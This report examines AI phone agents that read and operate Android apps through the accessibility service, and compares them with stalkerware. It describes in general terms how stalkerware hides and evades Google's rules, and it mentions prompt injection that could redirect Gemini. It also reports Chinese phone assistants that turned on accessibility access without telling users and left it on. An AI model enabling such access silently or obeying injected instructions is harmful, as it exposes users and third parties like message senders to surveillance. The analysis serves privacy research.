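# AI agents that operate phones as a means of covert surveillance

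## How does an AI agent read and operate a phone?

A phone agent is an AI system that reads a phone's screen and operates its apps to carry out a task. If its user asks for a ride to the airport, the agent opens the ride app, enters the destination and leaves the user to press the last button. Phone makers have begun to build such agents into their devices, and independent developers offer others as apps. The agent has to see what other apps display and press their buttons, which phones normally don't allow apps to do.

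On Android, many agents use the accessibility service, which lets an approved app read other apps' screens and act in them. Google made it for people with disabilities, but stalkerware, software that some people use to spy on a partner or relative, has relied on it too. An AI agent sold as a convenience may therefore have the same access as a covert surveillance tool, and someone who can reach another person's phone might use the agent to watch that person. How far this is possible depends on what the access includes and who can grant it.

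### The sandbox and the exception to it

Android normally keeps apps apart by giving each one its own user ID and running it as a separate process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation. Google's technical description of the arrangement, *Application Sandbox*, gives the example of an app A that tries to read app B's data or dial the phone without permission. The kernel stops it because app A lacks the privileges. An attacker generally has to break the kernel's security to get out of the sandbox on a properly configured phone.

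A screen reader could not work under that rule. TalkBack, Google's screen reader for blind users, has to read out whatever app is on the screen, and a person who cannot touch the screen needs software that can press the buttons in every app. Android allows both through its accessibility service. *DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of malware that abuses this service, describes it as an exception to the sandbox design.

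An accessibility service can read the conversation a messaging app is showing, but it cannot open the file in which the app stores its conversations. The service can also scroll up and open other chats, so this limit protects less than one might expect. Encryption does not stop the service from reading messages, because an app such as Signal encrypts them between phones but has to decrypt them for display. MITRE's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists a malicious program called VajraSpy that used accessibility features to intercept WhatsApp and Signal communication.

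### What an accessibility service receives and can do

Android reports changes on the screen to the accessibility service as events. Google's developer reference, *AccessibilityService*, lists 22 types of event, including button taps, edits to a text field, window changes and notification changes. The service's developer chooses which types it receives and from which apps, and can choose all of them.

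From an event, the service can get the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, text and fields on the screen. For a chat, the tree might have a branch for the conversation, with an entry for each message that holds its text, followed by entries for the text box and the Send button, which is marked as clickable. A program that reads the tree gets the exact text without image recognition. The service can also take screenshots, except of windows with secure content, for which Android returns an error.

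Google's *Create an accessibility service* shows developers how to make such a service press buttons, scroll lists, and tap or swipe anywhere on the screen. The service can also type into fields, go Back or Home, open the notifications and lock the phone. Much legitimate software depends on these abilities. MITRE's *Input Injection* (2019) gives the example of password managers, which use them to fill in text fields.

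Xu and colleagues traced the whole sequence by which malware reads and operates a phone, and most of it is the same in a screen reader. When an element on the screen changes, Android passes the event to every service that listens for it. The service reads the text in the tree and may then issue an action that has the same effect as a user's tap. Malware also sends the text to its operator's server. A phone agent whose AI model runs in the cloud sends screen content off the phone too, though for a different purpose.

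According to Google, an app's accessibility service starts only when the user turns it on in the phone's settings, and it stops when the user turns it off there or when it switches itself off. Until then, it runs in the background without having to ask again. Android cannot tell whether the person who turned it on owns the phone. The installer (the person who sets up the software or grants its permissions) may be anyone who can unlock the phone and open its settings.

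### The agent's loop

An accessibility service provides access. In a phone agent, an AI model chooses what to do with it. Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *PriMobiBench*, a study of privacy in phone agents, describe a loop of perception, decision and action, which typically runs like this:

1. The agent captures the present screen as a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both.
2. It passes the capture to the model, together with the user's task and usually a record of the steps so far.
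3. The model returns an action, such as a tap, a swipe, some text to type or a short wait.
4. The agent carries out the action and captures the new screen. The loop goes on until the task is complete or the user has to take over.

The model's answer can be just a pair of numbers giving the position of a tap. In *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use*, Schmid has the model give positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the phone's resolution. A small program between the model and the phone converts these positions to pixels. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, a tap at (500, 250) lands about 540 pixels from the left edge and 600 from the top.

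Of the ten agents and models that Cen and colleagues compare, six work from screenshots alone and four can also use the accessibility tree. Screenshots are easy to obtain in almost any app, while the quality of a tree depends on the labels that the app's developer supplied. The ten systems' success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of test tasks for such agents, ranged from 65.9 to 84.5 per cent, and the best result came from an agent that could use both. Several of the systems used 2025 models, such as GPT-5, that newer models have since surpassed.

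The model often runs in the cloud because it tends to need more computing power than a phone has, so the agent sends it screenshots over the internet. The provider may keep these screenshots, by default for up to 30 days in its abuse-detection logs, and longer in some stored conversations. A single task can therefore leave a series of screenshots on a company's computers, and Cen and colleagues found that AI models can extract much of the private information in such images.

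### Booking a table from a chat message

Suppose Tom messages Nadia in an app to suggest dinner on Friday at seven, names a restaurant, and asks her to book for two. Nadia tells her phone agent to book the table Tom suggested. The agent works through the accessibility service and uses a model in the cloud.

| Step | What the agent reads | What may leave the phone | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
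| 1. Start | Nadia's instruction and the list of her apps | Both, to the model's provider | Opens the messaging app |
| 2. Find the chat | The chat list, with names and the first words of recent messages | The whole list as it appears on the screen, including other people's messages | Taps Tom's name |
| 3. Read the message | The visible part of the conversation | Tom's suggestion and whatever stands around it | Notes the restaurant, day, time and number of guests, and opens the booking app |
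| 4. Search | The booking app's first screen, perhaps with past reservations | That screen, to the provider; the search, to the booking company | Types the restaurant's name and picks Friday at seven for two |
| 5. Fill in the form | Nadia's name, telephone number and email address, if the app has stored them | The form, to the provider | Completes the empty fields |
| 6. Confirm | The summary of the reservation | The summary, to the provider; the reservation, to the booking company and the restaurant | Stops for Nadia's approval, then taps the last button |

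To find the four facts the task required from the chat, the agent passed on the names of Nadia's other contacts, fragments of their messages and part of a conversation with Tom, who was given no choice about this. The first three steps would be almost the same if the agent had been told to report what Tom wrote.

Nadia would see much of this if she were looking at her phone, because an accessibility service acts in the app that is in the foreground. She would see the messaging app open, the chat list scroll and the booking form fill up. A service that only records the text of each screen while she uses the phone herself changes nothing she could notice on the screen.

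The stop in step 6 is the developer's choice. Android does not ask the user to confirm each tap an accessibility service makes, so an agent could complete the booking and send Tom a reply before Nadia has seen either. Google has been more careful with its own assistant, Gemini, which operates selected apps on some Pixel and Samsung phones without using the accessibility service. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, and it may hand control back to the user for passwords, payment details and the final step of a transaction.

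### Other routes to the screen

Android has several other mechanisms that can read the screen, operate the phone, or both. Google's *Media projection* describes screen capture, which records the display but cannot tap anything. Google marks it with a large chip in the status bar because people had exposed financial and other private data without realising they were sharing their screens.

An agent can run its loop on a connected computer and control the phone through adb, a developer tool that sends commands to the phone. According to Google's *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*, someone first has to turn on a developer option that Android hides by default, then accept that computer's key in a dialog on the phone.

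The INJECT_EVENTS permission lets software send artificial taps and keystrokes to any app. Android treats it as a signature permission, given only to software that carries the same cryptographic signature as the system, so an ordinary app cannot get it. Google's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*, a note on a revision of Android's code, lists the holders as the system itself and the command shell through which adb works. A phone maker can give the permission to an agent of its choice, as in the case of the Doubao phone, a Chinese handset with a built-in agent from ByteDance.

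Computer Control is Android's built-in form of screen automation, which operates an app by imitating a user's taps and typing instead of using an interface that the app provides for software. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only assistants preloaded by the phone maker can use it. The assistant asks for a session with up to six apps, and if the user agrees, Android runs them on a virtual display in the background. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* ended in July 2026 with a decision that Google must open this feature to rival assistants.

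Finally, AppFunctions let an agent use an app without reading its screen. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, an app's developer declares functions such as "create note", Android indexes them, and an agent picks one and supplies the details. If Nadia's booking app offered a function for reservations, the agent could give it the four facts from Tom's message without reading any of the app's screens. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, the app's developer decides what AppFunctions make available, whereas under Computer Control the assistant navigates an app whose developer has changed nothing. A function can still give an agent access to private information, as in one of Google's examples, which searches the user's email and returns summaries.

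| Route | What it allows | Who can grant it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | Reading and acting in other apps | Anyone who can open the unlocked phone's settings, once | A request to confirm at the start and an entry in the settings; apps that move while an agent operates them |
| Screen capture | Pictures of the screen, no taps | The user, again for every session | A consent dialog, then a chip in the status bar on recent versions; capture stops when the phone locks |
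| Connected computer (adb) | Reading and acting | Anyone who can change the developer settings and accept the computer's key | A dialog for a new computer; apps that move on the screen |
| INJECT_EVENTS | Taps and keystrokes in any app, no reading | The maker of the phone's system software | No permission dialog; otherwise whatever the maker decides to show |
| Computer Control | Reading and acting in chosen apps, on a virtual display | The phone maker, who preloads the assistant, and then the user | A system dialog; with Gemini, also a live view and a notification chip |
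| AppFunctions | Single functions that an app offers | Android, to authorised system assistants only | Whatever the assistant displays; the app itself need not open |

*Android's Agentic Future*, a statement of Google's security plans, describes the notification chip. While Gemini is automating an app, the user can watch it live or do something else, but cannot dismiss the chip. The accessibility service has no such requirement. It is the only one of these routes that an ordinary app can request and that lets the app both read and operate the phone, and access continues after a single approval. Those properties attract independent agent developers, as they attracted the makers of stalkerware.

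Ordinary iPhone apps have no equivalent. Apple isolates apps much as Android does, and according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, a third-party app can get information other than its own only through services that the operating system explicitly provides. None of those services lets one app read and operate the others. Apple's list of permissions has entries for screen recording and keystroke monitoring under macOS, the system for Mac computers, but not under iOS, the system for iPhones. One app also cannot directly call the functions that another offers to software. Siri or the Shortcuts app has to coordinate, as a developer assumed when asking a question in a 2026 session that Apple published. These limits on apps do not stop a person who knows the owner's Apple account password from looking at what the phone stores in that account.

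### Who might be watching

Stalkerware is software that one person uses to monitor another person's device without that person's knowledge or consent. A location-sharing app is stalkerware if one partner secretly installs it on the other's phone, but not if both agree to use it. A phone agent could likewise become stalkerware without any change to its code.

In this kind of covert monitoring, the watcher usually knows the monitored person. A partner, former partner or parent may have held the phone, may know its passcode, and can answer any dialog Android shows. The person installing the software then sees any request for consent, and the monitored person never does.

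Data collection by the agent's maker differs in that the company discloses it, at least in its terms, and has no particular interest in Nadia, but it can still be extensive. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying explanations, the screenshots Gemini takes during screen automation may include anything visible in the app. If the user has left the Keep Activity setting on, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity. Only the user can turn the setting off, even though Tom's messages may also appear in the screenshots.

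A criminal who takes over a phone is typically a stranger who wants money, and usually does it with malware that tricks the owner into turning on an accessibility service. Xu and colleagues examined 9,850 malware samples that request this access and found that 4,291 targeted particular apps, 215 in all, and that 3,579 targeted banking apps. One program, Cerberus, had a routine for the American banking app Chime that recognised the home page, opened the transfer page, filled in a recipient and pressed the button to send the money. The sequence is much like the one an AI agent follows to book a table, except that the criminal wrote out every step in advance instead of leaving a model to choose them.

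Criminals can also exploit a phone agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or message that the agent will read. Google warns that such instructions could make Gemini change a delivery address or send messages through an app. The attacker does not need to install software on the phone, because the agent already has the necessary access.

The three cases can overlap. For example, Google saves Gemini chats to the user's account when Keep Activity is on, so a partner who can sign in to that account may be able to read them without touching the phone.

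## How did stalkerware use the accessibility permission?

Stalkerware makers sell to people who can get hold of someone else's phone for a few minutes. Their apps typically cost between $30 and $100 a month and take no special skill to use. In *No Privacy Among Spies* (2023), Liu, Rao and colleagues examined 14 leading Android products and found that they work in much the same way. The customer opens an account on the maker's website, takes the other person's unlocked phone, installs the app from outside Google Play and approves the long list of permissions it requests. After that the customer doesn't need the phone again. The app uploads what it collects for the customer to read on a website, and the customer can send it commands, such as to record sound.

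The app also has to stay out of sight, and 13 of the 14 had code to remove their icon from the phone's list of apps. Android 10 blocked the usual way of doing this, so most of the makers switched to dull names and icons. Spyhuman, for example, appeared as "Wi-Fi". Two others found another way to keep their icon off the list. When the researchers reported this method, Google replied that it did not consider it a security vulnerability.

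### Why the permission screen fails

Liu and colleagues conclude that Android's permission model fails entirely when the installer responds to permission requests instead of the monitored person. Adding more permissions would not have helped much, because the installer would have approved those too. Other researchers had proposed that Android require approval before an app records sound. Liu and colleagues object that requiring approval for every recording would make ordinary apps tiresome to use, while requiring it only once, at the start, would again leave the decision to the installer.

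The apps relied mainly on the accessibility service to collect WhatsApp conversations, which no ordinary Android permission covers. They did not need the service for much of what they collected. All 14 apps collected contacts, call logs, text messages, calendar data and location, and Android has ordinary permissions for these.

### What the apps took

Liu and colleagues translated each app back into readable code and traced how it carried out each function. They checked their understanding by writing an app that did the same things on a Pixel 4 running Android 11.

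All 14 products could collect data from other apps. If the monitored person opened WhatsApp, the accessibility service read the messages as they appeared on the screen. It also recorded what the person typed in any app. Developers can block accessibility services from a text field, but few do, and blocking them makes the field harder to use for people who depend on a screen reader. Nine products also read notifications, which show the text of new messages but not the pictures.

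Two improvements Google made to the accessibility service helped stalkerware record calls and take screenshots. Before Android 10, only one app at a time could use the microphone. Google relaxed this limit for accessibility services so that they could recognise speech while another app was listening, and stalkerware makers used the change to record WhatsApp calls. Android 11 then gave accessibility services a simple function for taking screenshots, which stalkerware had previously done by opening an invisible window. Nine of the 14 products could take screenshots.

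The vendors protected this material badly. Liu and colleagues opened test accounts and looked for ways an outsider could reach the data. Four apps sent at least some of it in a way that an eavesdropper on the same network might intercept. TheTruthSpy sent everything without encryption, including the customer's email address and password, and anyone logged in to one account could retrieve the messages, contacts, locations and pictures in another. Six apps kept photos, recordings or live video at web addresses that opened without a login, although three of them used addresses that an outsider could not realistically guess.

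Some vendors also kept data they no longer needed. Spyic's free trial uploaded the monitored person's data but showed it only to customers who went on to pay, and Spyic kept the data even if they never did. TheTruthSpy continued collecting data after the subscription had expired. Liu and colleagues reported the security flaws to the vendors in June 2022, and none had replied three months later. They point out that the market will not correct these problems, because the people harmed by a leak are not the vendors' customers.

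### How the apps responded to new rules

Liu and colleagues describe the products as they were in about 2022. *Catch Me If You Scan* (2025), by Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings at Cambridge, traces what happened to four brands over 13 years as Google tightened its rules. The study uses 82 app files, of which 75 were official releases from 2012 to 2025 and seven were copies from markets for modified apps.

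The brands differed in how openly they sold surveillance. TheTruthSpy was marketed for spying on partners until it was renamed PhoneParental. Cerberus was marketed as an anti-theft tool. TrackView offered live access to a phone's camera, microphone and location. The makers of mSpy sold a full surveillance product on their website and a milder one, mLite, on Google Play. The researchers read the code of every file and ran apps on two test phones. To avoid giving stalkerware makers money, they judged paywalled functions from the code alone.

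Google had tried to restrict stalkerware through its store's rules and through changes to Android. The store's rules don't apply to apps downloaded from the maker's website. Each app declares the Android version it was written for, and many of Android's restrictions apply only to apps that declare a recent version, so a stalkerware maker could avoid them by continuing to declare an old one.

| Rule | What Google required | Response outside Google Play | Response on Google Play |
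|---|---|---|---|
| Store policy, October 2018 | Only apps with a core need for them may read call logs and text messages | TheTruthSpy and mSpy ignored it | mLite kept the permissions until December 2019, 11 months after the deadline; Google removed Cerberus, which went on selling from its website |
| Store policy, October 2020 | Monitoring apps must stay visible, show a permanent notification, obtain consent and declare themselves as monitoring tools | All ignored it | mLite added the declaration in June 2023; TrackView and the new Cerberus store app did not |
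| Android 8 | Apps that use the camera or microphone in the background must show a notification | mSpy gave its notification the title "Foreground Service" | mLite made its notification icon transparent |
| Android 10 | Apps lose general access to the phone's files | mSpy used an opt-out; TheTruthSpy and Cerberus went on declaring older versions | TrackView used the opt-out |
| Android 12 | Users may grant an approximate location instead of a precise one | TheTruthSpy sent the installer back to the settings until the precise location was on | mLite stopped working without the precise location |

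Two makers split their products to stay on Google Play. TrackView put a viewer there that works as a remote control, and offered the app that does the monitoring on its own website. Some versions of the viewer linked to that app, in violation of Google's policy. Cerberus returned to the store in 2023 with a reduced version that takes a picture only after a failed attempt to unlock the phone. The version on its website takes one whenever the customer sends the command.

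None of the rules in the table dealt with the accessibility service, which Google restricted separately. Cerberus, mSpy and TheTruthSpy had adopted it by 2018, apparently without sharing any code. Vijay and colleagues found it in their website versions from then on. A 2018 version of TheTruthSpy looked for the field in which WhatsApp displays the text of a message. The 2024 versions of Cerberus no longer had to be written for particular apps. They went through the whole accessibility tree of whatever was on the screen and saved the text they found, which in effect recorded the person's typing. Cerberus did not advertise this.

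Earlier stalkerware relied more on rooted phones, which have had Android's normal limits removed. On a rooted phone, TheTruthSpy could force BlackBerry's messaging app to close, probably so that it could copy the file with the chats. From mid-2018, stalkerware makers largely stopped writing their own code to detect rooted phones. Vijay and colleagues suggest only that rooting no longer brought them much benefit. The accessibility service may have made rooting unnecessary by giving them the chats on any phone. The timing fits this explanation, but the study doesn't establish it.

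Vijay and colleagues conclude that Google's policies mostly moved the abuse elsewhere instead of ending it. The study supports this for the four brands, but the researchers chose them partly because they had been active recently, so makers that gave up under the new rules were unlikely to be sampled. The code also shows only what an app's developer built, and doesn't prove that every paid function still worked on a new phone in 2025.

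*The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues, 2018) identified 18 spyware apps available outside the app stores. Fourteen of them were still in business four years later, when Liu and colleagues chose their sample.

### Apps with a legitimate purpose

Chatterjee and colleagues also described dual-use apps, which are harder to deal with. These apps have a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone or keeping an eye on a young child, but can also be used to spy on someone. For example, one partner might secretly install a location-sharing app that Google Play has good reason to carry. Some developers advertised their dual-use apps for watching a partner.

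In *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022) searched Google Play in several languages and found 3,988 dual-use apps across 27 countries. Google had promised in 2020 to act against searches for ways to spy on a partner, but its success varied by language and country.

The 2018 study also found that dedicated anti-spyware apps for phones recognised fewer than 7 per cent of the samples. Newer results are mixed. Vijay and colleagues ran their files through a service that combines more than 60 security scanners. About half of the scanners flagged TheTruthSpy, three flagged the full mSpy product of 2025, and none flagged the Google Play version of Cerberus. That version is milder than the one on the Cerberus website, which justifies some of the difference. But a scanner can only examine the app, and whether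 a dual-use app is spying on someone depends on who installed it and whether the other person knows.

According to Liu and colleagues, most stalkerware vendors began to describe their products as tools for monitoring children or employees after US prosecutors charged the maker of the StealthGenie app in 2014. TheTruthSpy, for example, became PhoneParental, but its functions and appearance stayed the same.

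### How common is stalkerware?

Nobody has a reliable count of monitored phones. Vijay and colleagues cite the security company Avast, which reported that its encounters with stalkerware rose by 239 per cent worldwide between 2020 and 2023, but the starting number is not stated. Avast sees only phones that run its software, and improvements to its scanner would also raise the number. The figure also excludes phones on which the person installing the stalkerware switched the scanner off, as at least one vendor allegedly told its customers to do. The data end in 2023, before most of the phone agents discussed in this report existed.

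Absolute numbers of monitored phones come mostly from leaks and press investigations of single vendors. According to a news report from February 2024, TheTruthSpy was on 50,000 Android devices. Liu and colleagues mention reports of individual vendors with hundreds of thousands of monitored phones. These numbers cannot be added up because they come from different years and some brands are the same product under another name.

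*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 85 per cent of American domestic violence practitioners had worked with clients who experienced abuse through technology. Each practitioner may see hundreds of clients, so this percentage does not show how many victims there are. It also covers far more than stalkerware, which is one of 28 means of abuse the paper lists, alongside shared cloud accounts, GPS trackers and social media. None of these figures separates out the apps that used the accessibility service.

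### Action against the makers

US regulators and prosecutors have acted against a handful of stalkerware makers. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that SpyFone sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's devices and required buyers to disable security protections on them. Its order banned SpyFone's chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from offering any monitoring product or service. Zuckerman later asked the FTC to lift or soften the order, but it refused on 8 December 2025 (EPIC, *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO’s Attempt to Evade Consent Decree*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner’s Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025), one reason was that Zuckerman had not complied with the order and had allegedly still failed to protect sensitive data in 2023.

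Criminal cases are rarer. The maker of StealthGenie pleaded guilty in 2014, paid a $500,000 fine and did not go to prison. The next conviction came more than 11 years later, when Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty in January 2026. His app recorded everything that happened on the screen as video. He had promoted it on YouTube as a way to check on a spouse and assured buyers that the person with the phone "won't be able to see it". CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* describes how an undercover agent posed as a customer and marketing partner to gather evidence.

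In April a federal judge in San Diego sentenced Fleming to a $5,000 fine and supervised release, with no jail time beyond one day already served. At the prices Liu and colleagues found, 50 to 170 customers together pay that much in a month. The company had closed in 2024, after a data breach. More cases may follow, since Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports that it was one of more than 100 stalkerware companies that federal investigators had looked into since June 2021.

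The charge against Fleming required knowledge that buyers would use the product mainly to intercept communications in secret, and Fleming's advertising made that easy to show. A company that sells a dual-use app but advertises only its legitimate use would be much harder to convict, even if some customers use it to spy.

### What made the permission open to abuse

Because the law reached so few stalkerware makers, protection depended largely on Android. The accessibility permission suited stalkerware partly because it was so broad that one approval gave it access to messages, passwords and browsing. Liu and colleagues call the permission a particularly large loophole in Android's consent system.

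Anyone holding the unlocked phone could grant the accessibility permission, and it stayed granted. An accessibility service starts again automatically when the phone restarts. Android sometimes switches off an accessibility service to save battery, and stalkerware makers did not rely on the service alone to keep their apps running.

Google has worked hardest on the remaining weakness, the lack of later notice, though mainly for other kinds of access. Android 12 shows an indicator whenever an app uses the camera or microphone, and its privacy dashboard lists the apps that used the camera, microphone or location in the past 24 hours. Liu and colleagues explain that these can fail because the owner may not be looking at the phone, a photo takes less than a second, and the microphone indicator is already on during a call, so secretly recording the call doesn't change it. The person installing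 a stalkerware app can also silence its notification during installation, and some vendors tell their customers to do so.

Android had no such indicator for the accessibility service, only an entry in the phone's settings under whatever name the app's maker had chosen.

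## How much do phone agents see and send in ordinary use?

Stalkerware is designed to collect messages and screenshots, and a phone agent collects some of the same material to do what its user asked. Nadia's agent, for example, sent off her chat list in order to book a table. Several research groups have measured how much private information such screenshots hold and whether AI models recognise it. Their results are fairly precise, but they come from tests of AI models. Much less is known about the phones people can buy, and about what stays readable after a task.

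### What a model can learn from the screenshots

Cen and colleagues built PriMobiBench to find out what a company that receives an agent's screenshots could learn about the user. They assumed that the company, or someone else with access to its records, only looks at the images and doesn't interfere with the agent.

The researchers invented 50 people and gave each a profile of 25 private attributes covering identity, social life, habits, health and money. An existing agent, Mobile-Agent-v3, then carried out common tasks in 16 Android apps, and details from the profiles appeared on the screens it passed through. The researchers entered about two-thirds of these details on the phone itself and added the rest to the screenshots with an image generator. The resulting 320 runs had about 11 screenshots each and contained 2,960 private details in all.

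Five AI models went through the images. GPT-5-mini was the best at picking out the details, with a success rate that the paper gives as 74.7 per cent in one place and 82.5 per cent in another. The weakest, a small open model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a success rate of about 44 per cent. When the researchers asked the models to profile each user, GPT-5-mini got up to 71 per cent of the attributes right and Qwen2.5-VL-7B up to 41 per cent.

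Some of this only required reading the screen, such as finding a name on a profile page. But GPT-5-mini also got 59 per cent of the attributes it had to infer, compared with 83 per cent of those that identify a person directly. It inferred interests, occupation and income from order records, search histories and the icons of installed apps, so blacking out names and telephone numbers would not prevent these inferences.

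People find such inferences hard to foresee. Cen and colleagues showed 16 volunteers the screenshots from agents' runs and asked how likely each kind of information was to leak. Where the volunteers rated the risk as low or were unsure, the models inferred the information correctly in 32 per cent of cases.

The paper also reports that exposure grows with repeated use, but it tested this by giving each model the same screenshots five times with its earlier answers in view. The small Qwen model's profiles improved from 33.7 to 52.3 per cent, and GPT-5-mini's improved by 8.2 points. A provider could therefore learn more by analysing the same images again. The experiment doesn't show how much more it would learn from a month of new tasks.

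PriMobiBench can't show how much private information a typical task exposes either, because the researchers decided how much to put on the screens. They also left out failed taps and unexpected pop-ups, which might expose more in real use. The invented details don't seem to have made the test too easy, since GPT-5-mini did about as well on unaltered screenshots that people had labelled by hand. Newer and larger models would probably extract more. The experiment didn't test whether any provider builds such profiles.

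### Do agents recognise private information?

An agent could limit the damage by detecting that a step involves private information and asking the user before it continues. *Mind the Third Eye! Benchmarking Privacy Awareness in MLLM-powered Smartphone Agents* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models for this on 7,138 scenarios from 50 English-language apps. Each scenario pairs a screenshot with an instruction, such as to log in with a particular password. GPT-4o wrote the instructions and the warnings a careful agent should give, and seven students checked them.

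Without a hint about privacy, the models gave a suitable warning in only 12 to 22 per cent of scenarios. An explicit hint raised the rate from 19 to 67 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 16 to 55 per cent for GPT-4o. The better models could therefore often recognise the risk, but rarely gave a warning without a hint. A developer can put such a hint in an agent's standing instructions, so a product may do better than its underlying model did in this test.

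Lin and colleagues also recorded how often each model classed a scenario as private. GPT-4o did so in 80 per cent of cases, while four of the seven models stayed below 36 per cent. Every scenario involved private information, so a model that classed everything as private would have scored 100 per cent. The test therefore does not show how often a cautious agent would interrupt its user unnecessarily. All seven models are also old now.

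*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and screens from real agent runs. It covers 241 runs on Android phones and PCs, with 4,080 screenshots in all. Human annotators marked each private detail and recorded its type, how risky it was and whether the agent needed it for the task. Eight models then had to find the same details.

| What the model had to do | Android, average | PC, average |
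|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a screenshot contains anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Find a private detail, with the right text in the right place | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Find it and also get its kind, risk and necessity right | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The middle row matters more for protection than the bottom row. To hide a detail such as a card number, a program has to locate it but doesn't need to know which category it belongs to. On Android, a filter built on the average model would miss almost half of these details.

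Both benchmarks test a model that has already received the screenshot. If that model runs in the cloud, its warning comes after the image has left the phone. The warning may still stop the agent from typing a password or sending a file, but it can't undo the upload of any messages that happened to be on the screen.

### Tests of phones on sale

The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank that belongs to a media group, examined six smartphones with AI agents (Sacks, 2026, *China's Agentic AI Controversy*). It found that the agents turned on accessibility access without notifying the user. This let them see chat logs and bank card passwords, and tap, long-press and swipe. Some phones turned the access off after the task, but others turned it on to order a ride through the Didi app and left it on.

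Because its access stayed on, the assistant could have kept reading the screen without asking for permission again, as stalkerware does, though this doesn't prove that it did. The assistants also appear to have skipped the step in which the user turns the service on in the phone's settings.

Privacy experts told the institute that users should get a notice before the access starts and a switch to control it. The institute called the actual situation "rather chaotic". Sacks doesn't name the six phones or say how many left the access on, so the account shows that the practice existed but not how common it was.

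An earlier press test supports this. A journalist from the Chinese paper Legal Daily tried several phone assistants, in a report carried by 海峡都市报 (2025), a newspaper in Fujian province. Some assistants asked for the accessibility permission, some had it on by default, and some offered no way to turn it off. According to the article, the assistants also relied heavily on cloud models.

Phones released since then may behave differently. In *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) writes that Honor and other makers first used the accessibility service because it was easy to adopt and worked with many apps. Banks and large apps then blocked the Doubao phone in December 2025, and Chinese industry bodies and ministries began to write rules for agents that operate other companies' apps. By September 2026, Xiaomi favoured interfaces that app developers provide,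 while OPPO and vivo combined system functions with simulated taps.

The assistants of the six largest Chinese phone makers had 535 million users by September 2025, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). That number presumably includes people who only set alarms or ask about the weather, and 杨 notes that people don't use the AI functions on their phones much. The number who let an assistant operate other apps is probably much smaller.

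### What remains after the task

A provider may keep screenshots in internal logs, but the user normally can't open these, so someone who later gets hold of the phone or the account can't either. The records useful to that person are the ones the agent's app displays, such as past conversations, reports on finished tasks and remembered preferences.

Nadia's conversation with her agent might contain her request and an answer that names Tom, the restaurant and Friday at seven. If the agent's app keeps its history, that answer would still be there after she deleted Tom's message. It would also be quicker to read than the chats, because the agent has already picked out the facts.

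It is hard for a user to know what data the Doubao phone's agent leaves behind after a task. An industry expert, whom Sacks cites from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, said that the phone uploads an image of the screen for each step of a task that needs planning. The expert said the server processes the image but does not store it or use it for training, and data from a new task overwrites the old. A separate function called global memory stores preferences on the phone, such as iced coffee without sugar, and is off by default.

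Soon after the phone's release, however, a user posted a video in which a bank balance appeared on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. Other users tried the same thing and found card balances and unpaid bills. Sacks doesn't identify the cause, but these reports don't necessarily contradict the expert. The company might delete every screenshot and still copy the agent's written answers to each device where the user is signed in.

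The account a phone agent uses matters as much as the phone. According to *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025), an article in the Chongqing business newspaper 重庆商报, the owner of the first Doubao phone signs in with a Doubao account instead of one from the phone's maker. A forgotten tablet still signed in to that account could therefore show what the agent found on the phone.

The default setting for global memory may also protect less than it appears to. 吕 (2026), in *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行*, tested the successor model in September 2026 for the business news outlet Yicai. When the phone first starts, it takes the user through a series of permissions, including one for global memory. The person who sets up the phone makes that choice, and someone else may be the one who later uses it.

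Users have little way to check what a company tells them about storage. Yang Zijiang, a lawyer quoted in the Legal Daily report, says users cannot find out whether a phone maker trains its models on their screenshots, or whether it removes identifying details first.

At a Fudan University seminar reported in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外* (宁, 2026), the lawyer Chi Cheng argued that agent makers should keep complete logs of what their agents do, so that auditors can check how they handle personal information. Such a log could show that an agent had read messages it didn't need for any task. But if anyone holding the unlocked phone could open the log, they could also see what the owner had been doing.

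### People who never agreed

Tom's message went to a model provider because Nadia has an agent, even though Tom did not install one himself. Sacks reports that people in China asked about bystanders like Tom when the Doubao phone appeared, because shared chats and files contain other people's information.

The published measurements cover little of what phone agents learn about the people who write to the phone's user. PriMobiBench scores what a model learns about the user, so its leakage rates leave out whatever the screenshots reveal about those other people. Lin and colleagues include communication content among their eight categories of private information and class more than 40 per cent of those cases as high-risk, but they don't separate the user's own words from other people's.

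The usual way of asking for consent wouldn't include Tom. The Chinese guidelines of December 2025 that 杨 describes require "double authorisation", meaning an agent needs permission from both the user and the app it operates, but not from Tom. He may benefit by accident if the app refuses, as WeChat did when it blocked the Doubao phone, but WeChat was protecting its own service and could reverse that decision.

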